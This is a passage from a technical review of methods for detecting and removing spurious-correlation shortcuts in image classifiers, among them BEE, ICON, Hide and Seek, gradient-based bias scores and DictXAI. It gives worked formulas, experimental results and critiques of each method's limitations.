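and the two can rank concepts differently. Suppose the similarity of "firemen" to the fire-truck weights rises from 0.60 to 0.62 during training, and that of "brick building" rises from 0.20 to 0.45. If both concepts have a similarity of 0 to some other class, BEE scores "firemen" higher, at 0.62 against 0.45, although training moved the weights much further towards "brick building". A high score may therefore describe an association that CLIP had before anyone fine-tuned it.

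Measuring the drift would fix this but introduce the opposite error. If CLIP's vectors already link firefighters to fire trucks, training would probably change the weights very little, and the auditor would miss the classifier's reliance on the cue. Neither measure would reveal an association inside the image encoder, which might already map a picture of firefighters to a vector close to that of a fire truck.

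Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally separate the dataset's influence from CLIP's. They think the dataset matters more, because ImageNet classifiers trained without CLIP also failed on the same pictures. With firemen present, accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1% for a ResNet-50, 55.9% for a large vision transformer and 4.6% for AlexNet, a much older network. This is good evidence that classifiers can learn the association from ImageNet, but CLIP could still have had it before fine-tuning. An auditor could check by running the classifier with its starting weights on the same pictures. If it already labels them "fire truck", the shortcut predates the fine-tuning.

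### Data and access

Training a counterpart requires enough images that break the suspected pattern, and a biased dataset has few of them. The original Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so four equal groups would contain 224 images in total. The researchers behind the shortcut groups pasted birds onto new backgrounds to make their own version with 10,000 training images. That isn't possible with brain scans, so the ADNI counterpart had to learn from 182 scans of women with Alzheimer's disease and 433 of healthy women. The auditor also needs an attribute label for every image in the balanced set.

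BEE needs no attribute labels and can work even when every training image follows the spurious correlation. Păduraru and colleagues tested this by removing every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data. They then trained the final layer with a penalty that kept all classes equally similar to each concept BEE had flagged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, while applying the same penalty to random class-neutral concepts gave 46.6%. On CelebA, identifying the shortcuts was not enough to remove them, and worst-group accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

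BEE requires a classifier built on a model that links images and text, and measuring drift also requires the classifier's starting weights. For a ResNet trained from scratch, the auditor can only apply BEE to a CLIP-based classifier trained on the same images and test whether the ResNet fails on the same concepts. BEE can also find only cues that appear in the captions. Generated captions would probably include firefighters, but they could easily omit a source tag in the corner of a photo, and an invisible sign of a patient's sex would never be on the list of concepts.

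## Telling a concept the classifier uses from one that is only correlated

A concept's activation can rise and fall with a classifier's output because the classifier uses the concept (reliance), or because the concept tends to appear with something else the classifier uses. Statistics on existing images can sometimes distinguish these cases. Changing the image or the activations gives more direct evidence but can introduce errors.

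### A sound classifier that looks biased

In an invented example, a classifier's "waterbird" output $y$ equals the amount of bird in the image, $b$. The amount of bird and the amount of water, $w$, each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.8. Water therefore also correlates at 0.8 with the output, although the classifier does not use it. An auditor who checks one concept at a time would flag water as a shortcut.

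The usual remedy is to put both concepts into one regression,

$$y \approx \beta_b\, b + \beta_w\, w .$$

This gives the bird a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0, which is correct. But the auditor doesn't know $b$, only the reference model's measurement of it, $b' = b + e$. If the error $e$ is unrelated to bird and water and has variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between bird and water, the weights become

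$$\beta_b = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}, \qquad \beta_w = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2} .$$

| Correlation of bird and water | Error variance | Weight of bird | Weight of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

With an error variance of 0.25, the sound classifier appears to rely on water. The measurement captures only part of the bird concept, and water helps predict the rest because the two are correlated. Collecting more images would not fix this, since the formulas already assume unlimited data.

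An error variance of 0.25 is not large, because the measurement still correlates at 0.89 with the true amount of bird. An error variance of 1 lowers that correlation to 0.71, which is also the average correlation Choi and Lim found between ConceptScope's activations and CLIP's similarity scores. With a variance of 1, water gets more than twice the weight of the bird.

The same error can make a biased classifier look less biased than it is. If the classifier uses only water and the reference model measures water with an error variance of 0.25, the two weights swap, and the bird gets a weight of 0.33 although the classifier ignores the bird.

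The safest remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to audit on images where bird and water are uncorrelated. When their correlation is 1, the two concepts are the same column of numbers, so no regression can separate their effects. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies DINOv2-based classifiers trained on data with this perfect correlation, where the bird and the background predict the labels equally well.

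### ICON: dividing a layer's variance among concepts

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict one concept from a layer's activations. Researchers often treat its accuracy as a measure of the concept's importance. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that this repeats the mistake of checking one concept at a time. Their alternative, ICON, considers all the available concepts together:

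1. Record a layer's activations for a set of images, along with every annotated concept and the true label. Rescale each variable to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of concepts that vary together as strongly as possible. This technique is partial least squares (PLS). Subtract what the pair explains and search for the next, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
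3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights. Regress the activation sum on the concepts in that order, crediting each one only with variance that the concepts before it have not explained.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs, as a share of the layer's total variance.

The shares and the unexplained remainder $\sigma_l^2$ then add up to 1 at every layer $l$:

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma_l^2 = 1 .$$

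This lets an auditor compare layers. A large remainder shows that the concepts leave much of a layer's content unexplained. The list includes the true label so that a concept that is only correlated with the label gets little credit.

The third step is a convention. When two concepts explain the same variance, it is impossible to tell from the data which one should be credited, so ICON attributes that variance to the concept with the larger weight. If ICON were applied to the output in the bird example, with an error variance of 0.25 and no label in the list, it would attribute 80% of the variance to the bird and 5% to water, which is much closer to the truth than the regression weights are.

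But the ranking reverses once the error variance exceeds about 0.56, because the measured bird concept then correlates less with the output than water does. At 0.6, water would get 64% and the bird about 14%. Including the label reduces this risk, since people usually record labels more accurately than a reference model measures concepts.

### The planted microscope

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in nine diagnostic classes. They removed the photographs that already showed a microscope lens, then pasted an artificial one into a chosen share of the melanoma photographs. They trained ten copies of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on data in which this share ranged from 0% to 90%.

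To check how much each network depended on the lens, they compared the network's accuracy on test pictures with and without the lens. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained at 10% to 7.0 points for the one trained at 90%. For these comparisons, they rescaled each method's scores so that the scores for nine artefacts and nine classes together added up to 100%. ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43% over the ten networks.

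The more important test used the network trained on images without a microscope lens. Rane and colleagues audited it on nine versions of the test set, in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers on all nine versions. The linear probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation and reached 12%, even though the network did not change. Scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high.

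They repeated the test with a timestamp that no network had seen in training, pasted next to the lens in some pictures. ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while TCAV's ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the audit set.

ICON also showed where the lens disappeared from the sound network. The lens was visible in the pictures, so early layers represented it in both the sound network and the one trained at 40%. The sound network had largely lost it by four layers before the output, while the biased network retained it through to the output. A concept's presence in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it.

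The experiment's figures have two limitations. The shares leave out the unexplained variance, which was about 55% at the sound network's output and 80% or more in the hidden layers. Rane and colleagues also assume that a network trained without the lens gives it no importance. This is reasonable, but an unfamiliar dark shape could still affect the output by accident. Comparing the network's output on the same pictures with and without the lens would test the assumption.

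A more serious gap is that the tests audited all ten biased networks for the lens on images where its correlation with melanoma was only 0.30. At a high correlation, the rule that protects a sound network could hide a real shortcut. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.6 times the true label plus 0.4 times the cue, with both on the same scale. At a correlation of 0.30, ICON would attribute 22% of the output's variance to the cue. At 0.94, it would attribute only 2% to the cue and 98% to the label, although the classifier uses the cue as much as before. A low ICON score is therefore reassuring only if the audit images include enough exceptions to the spurious correlation.

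### Simulated images and brain scans

Rane and colleagues used simulated pictures, which gave them a known answer for every concept. The concepts they tested for each network included some that did not affect the picture but correlated with others that did. As those correlations rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's scores for the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON was also the most accurate of eight methods in the two hidden layers they examined, though an ordinary regression measure did slightly better at the output.

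They then used ICON on a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the output mainly to the person's sex, while the linear probe also ranked several health measures highly. When they trained a new network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's attribution, because most of the accuracy above chance disappeared when the correlation was removed.

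For a network that estimates age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status highest after age, but ICON gave it almost no importance. Rane and colleagues tested whether the network's estimate still varied with each of eight concepts after accounting for age and the other seven. It did only for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, which did not include employment status.

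ICON needs annotated concepts, and the experiments used labels from people or records rather than from a reference model. An auditor could use CLIP's concept activations instead, but these would add measurement error, and one of the candidate concepts might be missing. Rane and colleagues also warn that ICON detects only linear relationships, and they recommend using another method to test the concepts it flags.

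### The same concept in a model trained without the bias

*Representation Is Not Reliance* (ICML 2026) compares a classifier trained on biased data with a counterpart trained without the bias, to distinguish concepts the classifier relies on from those it only represents. The study extracts candidate shortcut concepts from the first classifier, defines each by example images, and then looks for the same concepts in the counterpart.

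The concepts were still present, distinct from one another, and located in coherent regions of the image. They also predicted the label again when the researchers restored the bias in the test images. So the model still represented the shortcut even though its training did not reward it, and on biased images the concept looked as useful as it did in the biased model. In these real networks, as in the bird example, whether a concept predicted the label depended on the images as well as the model.

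The study therefore also weakened the identified regions, which changed how much the biased model's predictions depended on the shortcut. It traced the concepts through most of the network's layers and found that they weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools information over the whole image. An auditor who looks for a small cue only in the last layer could miss it.

A probe can also miss a concept that the classifier uses. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that information may affect the output before a linear model can easily read it from the activations. It also describes layers where a cue's effect on the activations has spread across the image, but the cue's original location still controls the prediction. Neither an accurate probe nor a map of where activations differ can replace a test of the output.

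### Gradient probes on misclassified images

An auditor can run a limited intervention without editing any images. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) examines which concepts would have to change to correct a classifier's mistakes. The method uses NMF to extract the concepts from the audited classifier, so it needs no reference model.

If a classifier relies partly on water, it will tend to miss waterbirds on land. Such a picture contains the bird but lacks the water, so correcting the output should add water. A landbird wrongly labelled "waterbird" should show the reverse, with the correction removing water. To measure this, Vitry and colleagues take the activations $a$ of each misclassified image and move them in the direction that reduces the error $L$:

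$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L .$$

They calculate the amount of each concept before and after the step of size $d$. For the missed waterbirds, $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share in which the concept is active after the step minus the share in which it was active before. For the images wrongly labelled "waterbird", $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the share before minus the share after. The bias score is their average,

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}) .$$

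For example, if water is active in 5 of 50 missed waterbirds before the step and in 40 after it, $E_{\text{FN}}$ is 0.7. If it is active in 18 of 20 false waterbirds before the step and in 6 after it, $E_{\text{FP}}$ is 0.6. The score of 0.65 is above the threshold of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues chose.

On Waterbirds, the most activating patches for concepts above that threshold were on average more than 80% background. Vitry and colleagues then removed the flagged concepts from the activations of new images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, compared with 45.4% for random concepts, though the random results varied widely.

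The CelebA concepts correlated only weakly with gender. Many showed hair, lips or eyes, which give some information about gender. The improvement suggests that some of the concepts mattered to the decision, but a classifier should look at hair to determine hair colour. A concept can therefore have a high bias score and still be part of what the label means.

The method also assumes that the missed images contain the legitimate evidence. For two classes, with activations taken just before a ResNet's final linear layer, the correction moves every image's activations along the same line. Whether it switches on a concept then depends largely on whether that concept was already active. If most of the missed waterbirds were half hidden by reeds, the correction could switch on the concept for the bird itself, and this legitimate concept would get a high $E_{\text{FN}}$.

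### When the audit images share the bias

The method learns only from errors, and a biased audit set contains few useful ones. Imagine a classifier that correctly labels 98% of waterbirds on water and 50% of those on land:

| 1,000 waterbirds in the audit set | Missed on water | Missed on land |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on water | 19 | 25 |
| 50% on water | 10 | 250 |

The balanced set has ten times as many informative errors. In the biased set, nearly half of the errors have some cause other than missing water, which makes the pattern harder to see. If every waterbird were on water, there would be no informative errors.

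Vitry and colleagues found a similar effect on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the digit. When the audit images had the same colour bias as the training images, high scores still pointed to colour concepts, but less reliably. They attribute the lower reliability to a shortage of informative errors and suggest collecting more difficult test images when a classifier makes few mistakes.

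They also tested classifiers trained without the colour bias. No concept in these classifiers scored above 0.7, but at the working threshold of 0.55 the method still flagged an average of 1.4 concepts when the audit images were biased and 2.1 when they were not. The flagged concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% and 75.5% respectively. The researchers conclude that the method does not invent biases, but given these results an auditor should treat a flagged concept as a candidate bias.

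Removing concepts can fail even when the classifier is biased. On Colored MNIST with a biased audit set, removal lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0%. Vitry and colleagues think the colour concepts also contained information about the digits' shapes. A drop in accuracy after removing a concept therefore doesn't show that the concept was legitimate.

### Hide and Seek: masking a concept in the image

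Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, propose a method that changes the image and needs only the classifier's outputs. SigLIP acts as the reference model, and its job is to locate each concept:

1. Convert a phrase such as "a photo of a person smiling" into a SigLIP text vector, and adjust the vectors so that different concepts overlap less.
2. Find the 50 images that fit the phrase best.
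3. In each image, select the patches whose similarity to the concept is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. This is about 7% of the patches.
4. Cover those patches in seven different ways, and keep the version that best removes the concept according to SigLIP.
5. Subtract the classifier's probability for the class after masking from its probability before. Average the differences over the images and divide by their standard deviation.

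If $M(x_i)$ is the probability for image $x_i$, $\tilde{x}_i$ the masked image, $K$ the number of images and $s_c$ the standard deviation of the differences, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(c) = \frac{1}{s_c}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(M(x_i) - M(\tilde{x}_i)\big) .$$

In the bird example, perfectly masking the water would leave the unbiased classifier's output unchanged, no matter how strongly birds and water were correlated. This is the main advantage of masking over regression. But the mask has to separate the bird from the water. If SigLIP's "water" region includes the bird's legs, masking it may lower the output and make the classifier look biased again.

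The work done with SigLIP can also be reused for other classifiers. Tokas and colleagues report that explaining a second classifier with the same images and concepts takes only another 6 to 11 seconds.

The evaluation compared the method's ranking of concepts with a reference ranking, obtained by blacking out each concept's annotated or automatically outlined region. For a ResNet-18, the rank correlation was 0.62 on CelebA and 0.32 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes. The best competing methods reached 0.32 and 0.17. The reference ranking also came from masking, so the comparison favours a masking method and would not reveal a fault that the method and the reference ranking share.

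Tokas and colleagues acknowledge this and ran another test with a planted shortcut. They trained separate classifiers after adding a block of colour, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of 10%. They measured each classifier's reliance on the block as its accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy on images with blocks. This difference becomes more negative as reliance grows.

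The average strength of Hide and Seek's scores correlated with the gap at 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, compared with 0.27 and −0.42 for TCAV. Tokas and colleagues scored real concepts, such as facial features, rather than the block itself, and found that these scores fell as the classifiers came to depend on the block.

The test therefore shows that the method can detect when a classifier relies less on real concepts, but not that it would find the shortcut. A classifier that has learned little about faces will respond weakly to masking any part of a face, so other masking methods would probably pass too. A harder test would add the block to the list of concepts and check whether the block's score rises.

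### What masking does to an image

A masked image is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If a black rectangle over a lake lowers the output, the cause could be the loss of the water or the unfamiliar rectangle. Tokas and colleagues recognise that a flat patch can itself affect a model's output, so they offer several ways to fill the masked area: blurring, black, white, an average colour, reversed hues, random noise and blurred noise. Each has drawbacks. For example, blurring looks more natural but keeps the average colour, so blurred water may still be blue.

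The selection rule doesn't solve this problem. It picks the version with the largest change towards the concept's absence, as measured by SigLIP, rather than the most natural-looking one. The audited classifier may respond quite differently to the same patch.

A useful control is to cover a random region of the same size and shape with the same filling. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, random masks lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.7 points. A substantial part of a drop can therefore come from covering part of the image, whatever that part shows. Hide and Seek does not subtract such a baseline.

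Large backgrounds pose a different problem, because the method can miss most of them. Suppose every water patch has the same high similarity to "water" and every other patch the same low one. Once water covers more than about 31% of the picture, none of it is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the method selects nothing. Real similarities vary, so the method would select some of the water, but most would stay visible. The background could then get a low score even if the classifier relies heavily on it.

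Probabilities can also hide an effect. Suppose masking the water lowers a two-class classifier's score for "waterbird" by 2 units, where a score of 0 means a probability of 50%. The probability drops from 99.8% to 98.2% if the score falls from 6 to 4, but from 73% to 27% if it falls from 1 to −1. An auditor who tests only clear pictures of waterbirds on water would see the small drop and could miss that the classifier relies on the water. An auditor can avoid this by recording the score itself rather than the probability, or by including pictures with scores near 0.

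Replacing the water with grass gives a more natural picture than covering it with a grey patch, though an image editor may also alter the bird. Adding the cue to other pictures is a further check, because damage to an image usually weakens a prediction and seldom pushes it towards one particular class. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed and added the source tag in PASCAL VOC. Adding it to a picture of a Ferrari made the classifier predict "horse", which damage to the picture would not explain.

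## DictXAI: a dictionary defined on the image instead of a reference model

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) presents DictXAI, which defines each concept as a pattern of pixels, such as a short stroke in a particular place, and describes an image as a sum of these patterns. Hide and Seek also works on the image itself, by changing it, but needs SigLIP to find each concept, whereas DictXAI needs no second network. Its dictionary doesn't depend on any network's activations, so an auditor can use the same entries for every classifier that takes images of the same size.

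### From pixels to dictionary entries

Write $x$ for the image as a list of pixel values and $d_1, \dots, d_K$ for the dictionary entries, each of which is itself a small image. The first step, sparse coding, finds how much of each entry the image contains:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j - x \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{K} |\alpha_j| .$$

This is the LASSO objective. It has the same two terms as the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, but the dictionary is fixed and only the amounts $\alpha_j$ change. Unlike in NMF, the amounts can be negative, so one entry can darken pixels that another has brightened.

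DictXAI, like ConSDL, solves for the amounts separately for each image, whereas an SAE predicts them with its encoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that solving for every input does not scale to modern language models. For small images the computation is manageable, and solving avoids the errors that Choi and colleagues found in the amounts SAE encoders predict.

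The sum only approximates the image, and a classifier might treat the approximation differently from the original. The second step therefore adds the difference back as a residual:

$$d_0 = x - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j, \qquad f(x) = f\Big(d_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j\Big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score for the class in question. The classifier now receives exactly the original image, split into named parts and a remainder.

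The third step divides the score among those parts. One way is occlusion, which subtracts an entry and records how far the score falls:

$$R_j = f(x) - f(x - \alpha_j d_j) .$$

Another is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network until each pixel $i$ has a share $R_i$. DictXAI then passes each pixel's share on to the entries, in proportion to what they contribute to its brightness:

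$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_j d_{j,i}}{x_i}\, R_i .$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 1 and a share of 0.5. If a pen stroke supplies 0.7 of the brightness, a planted stripe 0.2 and the residual 0.1, their parts of the share are 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05.

The auditor should also look at the residual's share, which may be large if the classifier relies on a faint texture that the sparse code leaves out.

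Much of this procedure is older than DictXAI. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2020), in *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features*, also placed a dictionary of image patterns in front of the classifier, kept the reconstruction error as a fixed offset, and used LRP to pass relevance back to the entries. Schnake and colleagues do not cite that work. They mainly add a wider choice of dictionaries and attribution methods, and an experiment in removing shortcuts.

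### Learned strokes and Gabor filters

Schnake and colleagues compare two dictionaries on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They learned the first from the training images, and its 800 entries mostly look like pieces of pen strokes.

The second consists of Gabor filters, which are small groups of parallel light and dark bands that fade towards the edges. A formula defines each one:

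$$d(p,q) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{p'^2+q'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\nu\, p'}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $p'$ and $q'$ are a pixel's coordinates measured from the filter's centre and rotated by the filter's angle, $\sigma$ sets the filter's size, and $\nu$ is fixed at 0.4. Combining 20 angles, 20 sizes and 25 positions gives 10,000 filters, and one uniform entry for overall brightness brings the dictionary to 10,001 entries.

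On the same 1,000 test images, the mean squared error was 0.017 for the learned dictionary and 0.032 for the Gabor dictionary, which has more than twelve times as many entries. The difference is unsurprising, since the learned entries only have to fit digits. Error alone is not a complete comparison, because a dictionary that needs fewer entries per image is easier to read.

In return, the auditor knows what every Gabor filter represents, because its angle, size and position are part of its definition. Nobody has to guess a name from its top images. Schnake and colleagues used this to plot which angles and positions counted for or against each of the digits 5 to 9. A learned stroke has no such coordinates, so someone has to look at it to tell what it represents.

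They also prove a limited form of stability. The effect on the score of adding a little more of an entry is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_j} = d_j^\top \nabla f(x),$$

which is the quantity TCAV computes for a concept vector, with the pixels in place of a hidden layer. If the classifier's gradient changes by at most $L$ times any change in the image, this effect changes by at most $L\,\lVert d_j \rVert$ times that change. The amounts $\alpha_j$ are harder to keep steady. Neighbouring Gabor filters look almost alike, so a small change in the image could shift much of the amount from one to the next.

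The proof also takes the dictionary as given. Schnake and colleagues learned theirs by training a small autoencoder, so a second training run might well produce different entries, as happens with SAEs trained on activations.

### Three planted artefacts

To test whether DictXAI can remove a shortcut, Schnake and colleagues planted three artefacts in MNIST: a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line in varying places, and a signature in the bottom right corner. Each had its own version of the dataset, made from 5,000 images, and appeared in every training image of the digit 6. The experiment then went as follows:

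1. Train five copies of a small convolutional network on the contaminated images, each with a different random seed.
2. Learn a dictionary of 400 entries from the contaminated images, and compute a heatmap $h_j$ for each entry, showing where in the image it affects the prediction.
3. Score each entry by how much its heatmap overlaps with a mask $m$ that marks the artefact, averaged over images: $S_j = \mathbb{E}[h_j^\top m]$.
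4. Subtract the $k$ entries with the highest scores from the images, and train the network again on the result.
5. Measure accuracy on a test set where the artefact appears in 20% of the images, spread evenly over the ten digits.

They repeated the last two steps for many values of $k$. The table shows the best result for each artefact, compared with networks retrained on images that never had it. The last column gives the share of pixels that ordinary LRP, which removes single pixels, had to remove to reach its best accuracy. The counts in brackets follow from the 400 entries and 784 pixels.

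| Artefact | Accuracy below clean data | Entries removed | Pixels removed with LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 0.7 points | 2.8% (11) | 7.5% (59) |
| Dotted line | 0.0 points | 5.8% (23) | 9.6% (75) |
| Signature | 0.2 points | 1.0% (4) | 5.7% (45) |

DictXAI also did better than four other methods. One removed square patches, one removed waves that span the whole image, and two removed wavelets, which are short waves from a fixed mathematical set. On the stripe and the dotted line, none of the four improved on the original, biased network. They damaged the digits, while DictXAI left almost ordinary-looking digits with a faint trace of the artefact.

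### Removal rather than discovery

The mask in the third step is an oracle, because Schnake and colleagues planted the artefacts and knew where they were. They used it to stand in for a person who inspects the entries. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it also means the experiment tests removal more than discovery. An auditor who didn't know about the stripe would have to notice it among the entries that matter for the digit 6. That seems feasible because the stripe looks nothing like part of a 6, but a piece of the dotted line could pass for a short pen stroke.

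The auditor would also have to decide when to stop removing entries. The figures in the table are the peaks of curves measured on the decorrelated test set, and an auditor with a real dataset usually has no such test set.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the networks were retrained. The main text describes a new network trained from scratch on the cleaned training data, while the supplement describes fine-tuning the five original networks for ten epochs on a cleaned copy of the biased test set. If the supplement is right, and both test sets come from the same 500 held-out digits, as they appear to, the networks were tested on digits they had already been trained on. The networks in the clean-data comparison would have had the same advantage, so the small gaps could still be meaningful, although 0.7 points on 500 images is only three or four digits.

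The faint trace that remains after cleaning still appears on every 6 and on no other digit. Ten epochs of fine-tuning at a low learning rate may not be enough for a network to learn it, but a network trained from scratch for longer might. The shortcut could therefore return in later models, although Schnake and colleagues claim that cleaning the data permanently prevents this.

Some of DictXAI's advantage over the other methods probably comes from its dictionary. The waves and wavelets are the same for any dataset, but DictXAI learned its entries from images that contained the artefact, so a few entries could be specific to the artefact. A run with the Gabor dictionary would have shown how much of the advantage remains with fixed entries.

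Because the dictionary is learned from the contaminated images, it depends on the data, though not on the classifier, and a cue that always appears with the same object could end up in the same entry as that object. The two are easy to separate in MNIST because the stripe stays the same while the handwriting varies, and the strokes that make up a 6 also occur in other digits, which have no stripe. A Gabor dictionary depends on neither the classifier nor the data, but it leaves a larger residual.

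### Strokes, edges and photographs

Schnake and colleagues did not test DictXAI on photographs, but some shortcuts in photographs resemble the planted artefacts. *Mark My Words* (2023) examined 20 networks trained on ImageNet and found that in some, such as GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), which shares two authors with the DictXAI paper, studies a network that uses such watermarks to recognise cartons, but it looks for them in a hidden layer. A watermark is laid over the picture, so a dictionary of added patterns could plausibly represent it, and the carton class would be a good next test.

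Textures are another promising case. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of spatial frequencies (fine or coarse repeating patterns) that are enough for a network to recognise a class. When they kept only about 5% of the frequencies in each image, convolutional networks and transformers still recognised some classes well. Most of these shortcuts corresponded to textures. A Gabor filter covers a narrow range of frequencies in one place, so adding up relevance over all positions could reveal reliance on these shortcuts even though no single dictionary entry would.

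It is much less clear that strokes and edges can express a shortcut such as "indoors". In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field learned a sparse dictionary from photographs of natural scenes. It contained small edge-like patterns at different angles, positions and sizes, none of which corresponds to a room. The paper left open whether the same approach could account for more complex structure.

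A classifier can still tell indoor from outdoor pictures by simple cues. In the MIT student report *Indoor/outdoor scene classification project*, Fitzpatrick sorted 1,343 consumer photographs with a linear classifier that used six measures of the whole image, including the amount of green, the change in brightness from top to bottom and the share of vertical lines. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for always answering "outdoor". A classifier that used these cues would rely a little on each of hundreds of edges and patches of colour, and each would rank low for the same reason as the split water entries.

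Adding up relevance by angle would recover the total for vertical edges, but the auditor would still have to work out whether those edges stand for a room. Fitzpatrick's later classifiers confidently labelled some outdoor photographs "indoor" when the front of a house filled the picture. A classifier that relies on vertical edges could therefore be using rooms, buildings or something else with straight sides as its shortcut. Masking doesn't solve this either, since Tokas and colleagues note that Hide and Seek can't score concepts such as lighting that have no particular location.

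The size of the dictionary is a further obstacle. With positions as closely spaced as in the MNIST dictionary, a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, would need about 640,000 Gabor filters, and more to cover colour or larger patterns. Apicella and colleagues had faced this problem earlier, so they learned a dictionary only for a small set of faces and divided ordinary photographs into segments. Schnake and colleagues suggest convolutional sparse coding, which slides each pattern across the image. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) explains that dictionaries learned from separate patches contain many shifted copies of the same pattern, and that the convolutional version yields a more varied set. The dictionary would then need fewer entries, but they would still be local patterns.

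Photographs also aren't sums of their contents. A bird hides the water behind it, and subtracting the water from a picture leaves a dark or grey area rather than land. The assumption that parts add up fits some other signals better. Schnake and colleagues applied DictXAI to electrocardiograms, with a dictionary of heartbeat waveforms, and to mass spectra of mixed microbes, with the measured spectra of single microbes as entries.

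## How the audit depends on the reference model's independence

A dictionary of Gabor filters is computed from a formula, so it doesn't depend on any training data. Most other audit designs take their concepts or standard of comparison from a second trained model. These designs rely on that model's errors and blind spots being at least partly unrelated to those of the audited classifier. How far this is true depends on what the two models have in common.

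### What two models can share

The reference model's independence from the classifier depends on the two models' training data, labels and objectives. Models trained on the same photographs can learn the same spurious correlations. Labels matter separately, because two models can learn from the same photographs with different targets. If annotators marked every distant bird on water as a waterbird, a classifier trained on those labels would learn the mistake, but a model trained without labels would not. The objective, meaning what training rewards, also affects which features a model learns. CLIP is trained to match pictures with texts, so any words visible in a picture are useful for that task.

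A model's architecture limits what it can detect, so two networks that shrink an image to a coarse grid may both lose a small metal token. Different initialisations, the sets of weights from which training starts, make otherwise identical runs differ. BEE deliberately forgoes this difference by using the classifier's own starting point as the reference, so the two models share whatever fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

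The auditor chooses the audit images, and this choice can make two models agree even if they have nothing else in common. If every waterbird in the photographs is on water, a model that recognises the bird gives the same answers as a model that recognises the water.

For each design, the table shows which of these ingredients the reference model shares with the audited classifier. The last column gives the source of the audit images.

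| Design (reference) | Training data | Labels | Objective | Architecture | Initialisation | Audit images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptScope (CLIP) | Separate, but dictionary fitted on ImageNet | Separate | Different | Varies | Separate | Mostly the classifier's dataset |
| Text-To-Concept, TEXTER (CLIP) | Separate, but map fitted on ImageNet | Separate | Different | Varies | Separate | Mostly the classifier's dataset |
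| Hide and Seek (SigLIP) | Separate | Separate | Different | Different | Separate | The classifier's dataset |
| RSVC (another ImageNet classifier) | Shared | Shared | Shared | Varies | Separate | The classifier's dataset |
| OSCAR (balanced counterpart) | Same collection, rebalanced | Shared | Shared | Shared | Separate run | The classifier's dataset |
| BEE (CLIP before fine-tuning) | Shared until fine-tuning | Shared until fine-tuning | Shared until fine-tuning | Shared | Shared | Captions of the training images |
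| DictXAI (no model) | Training images, or none for Gabor filters | None | None | None | None | The classifier's dataset |

Reference models that serve as measuring instruments have the least in common with the classifier. OSCAR's reference model shares almost everything with the classifier, as it should, because this leaves the balance of the training data as the main difference that could explain a disagreement.

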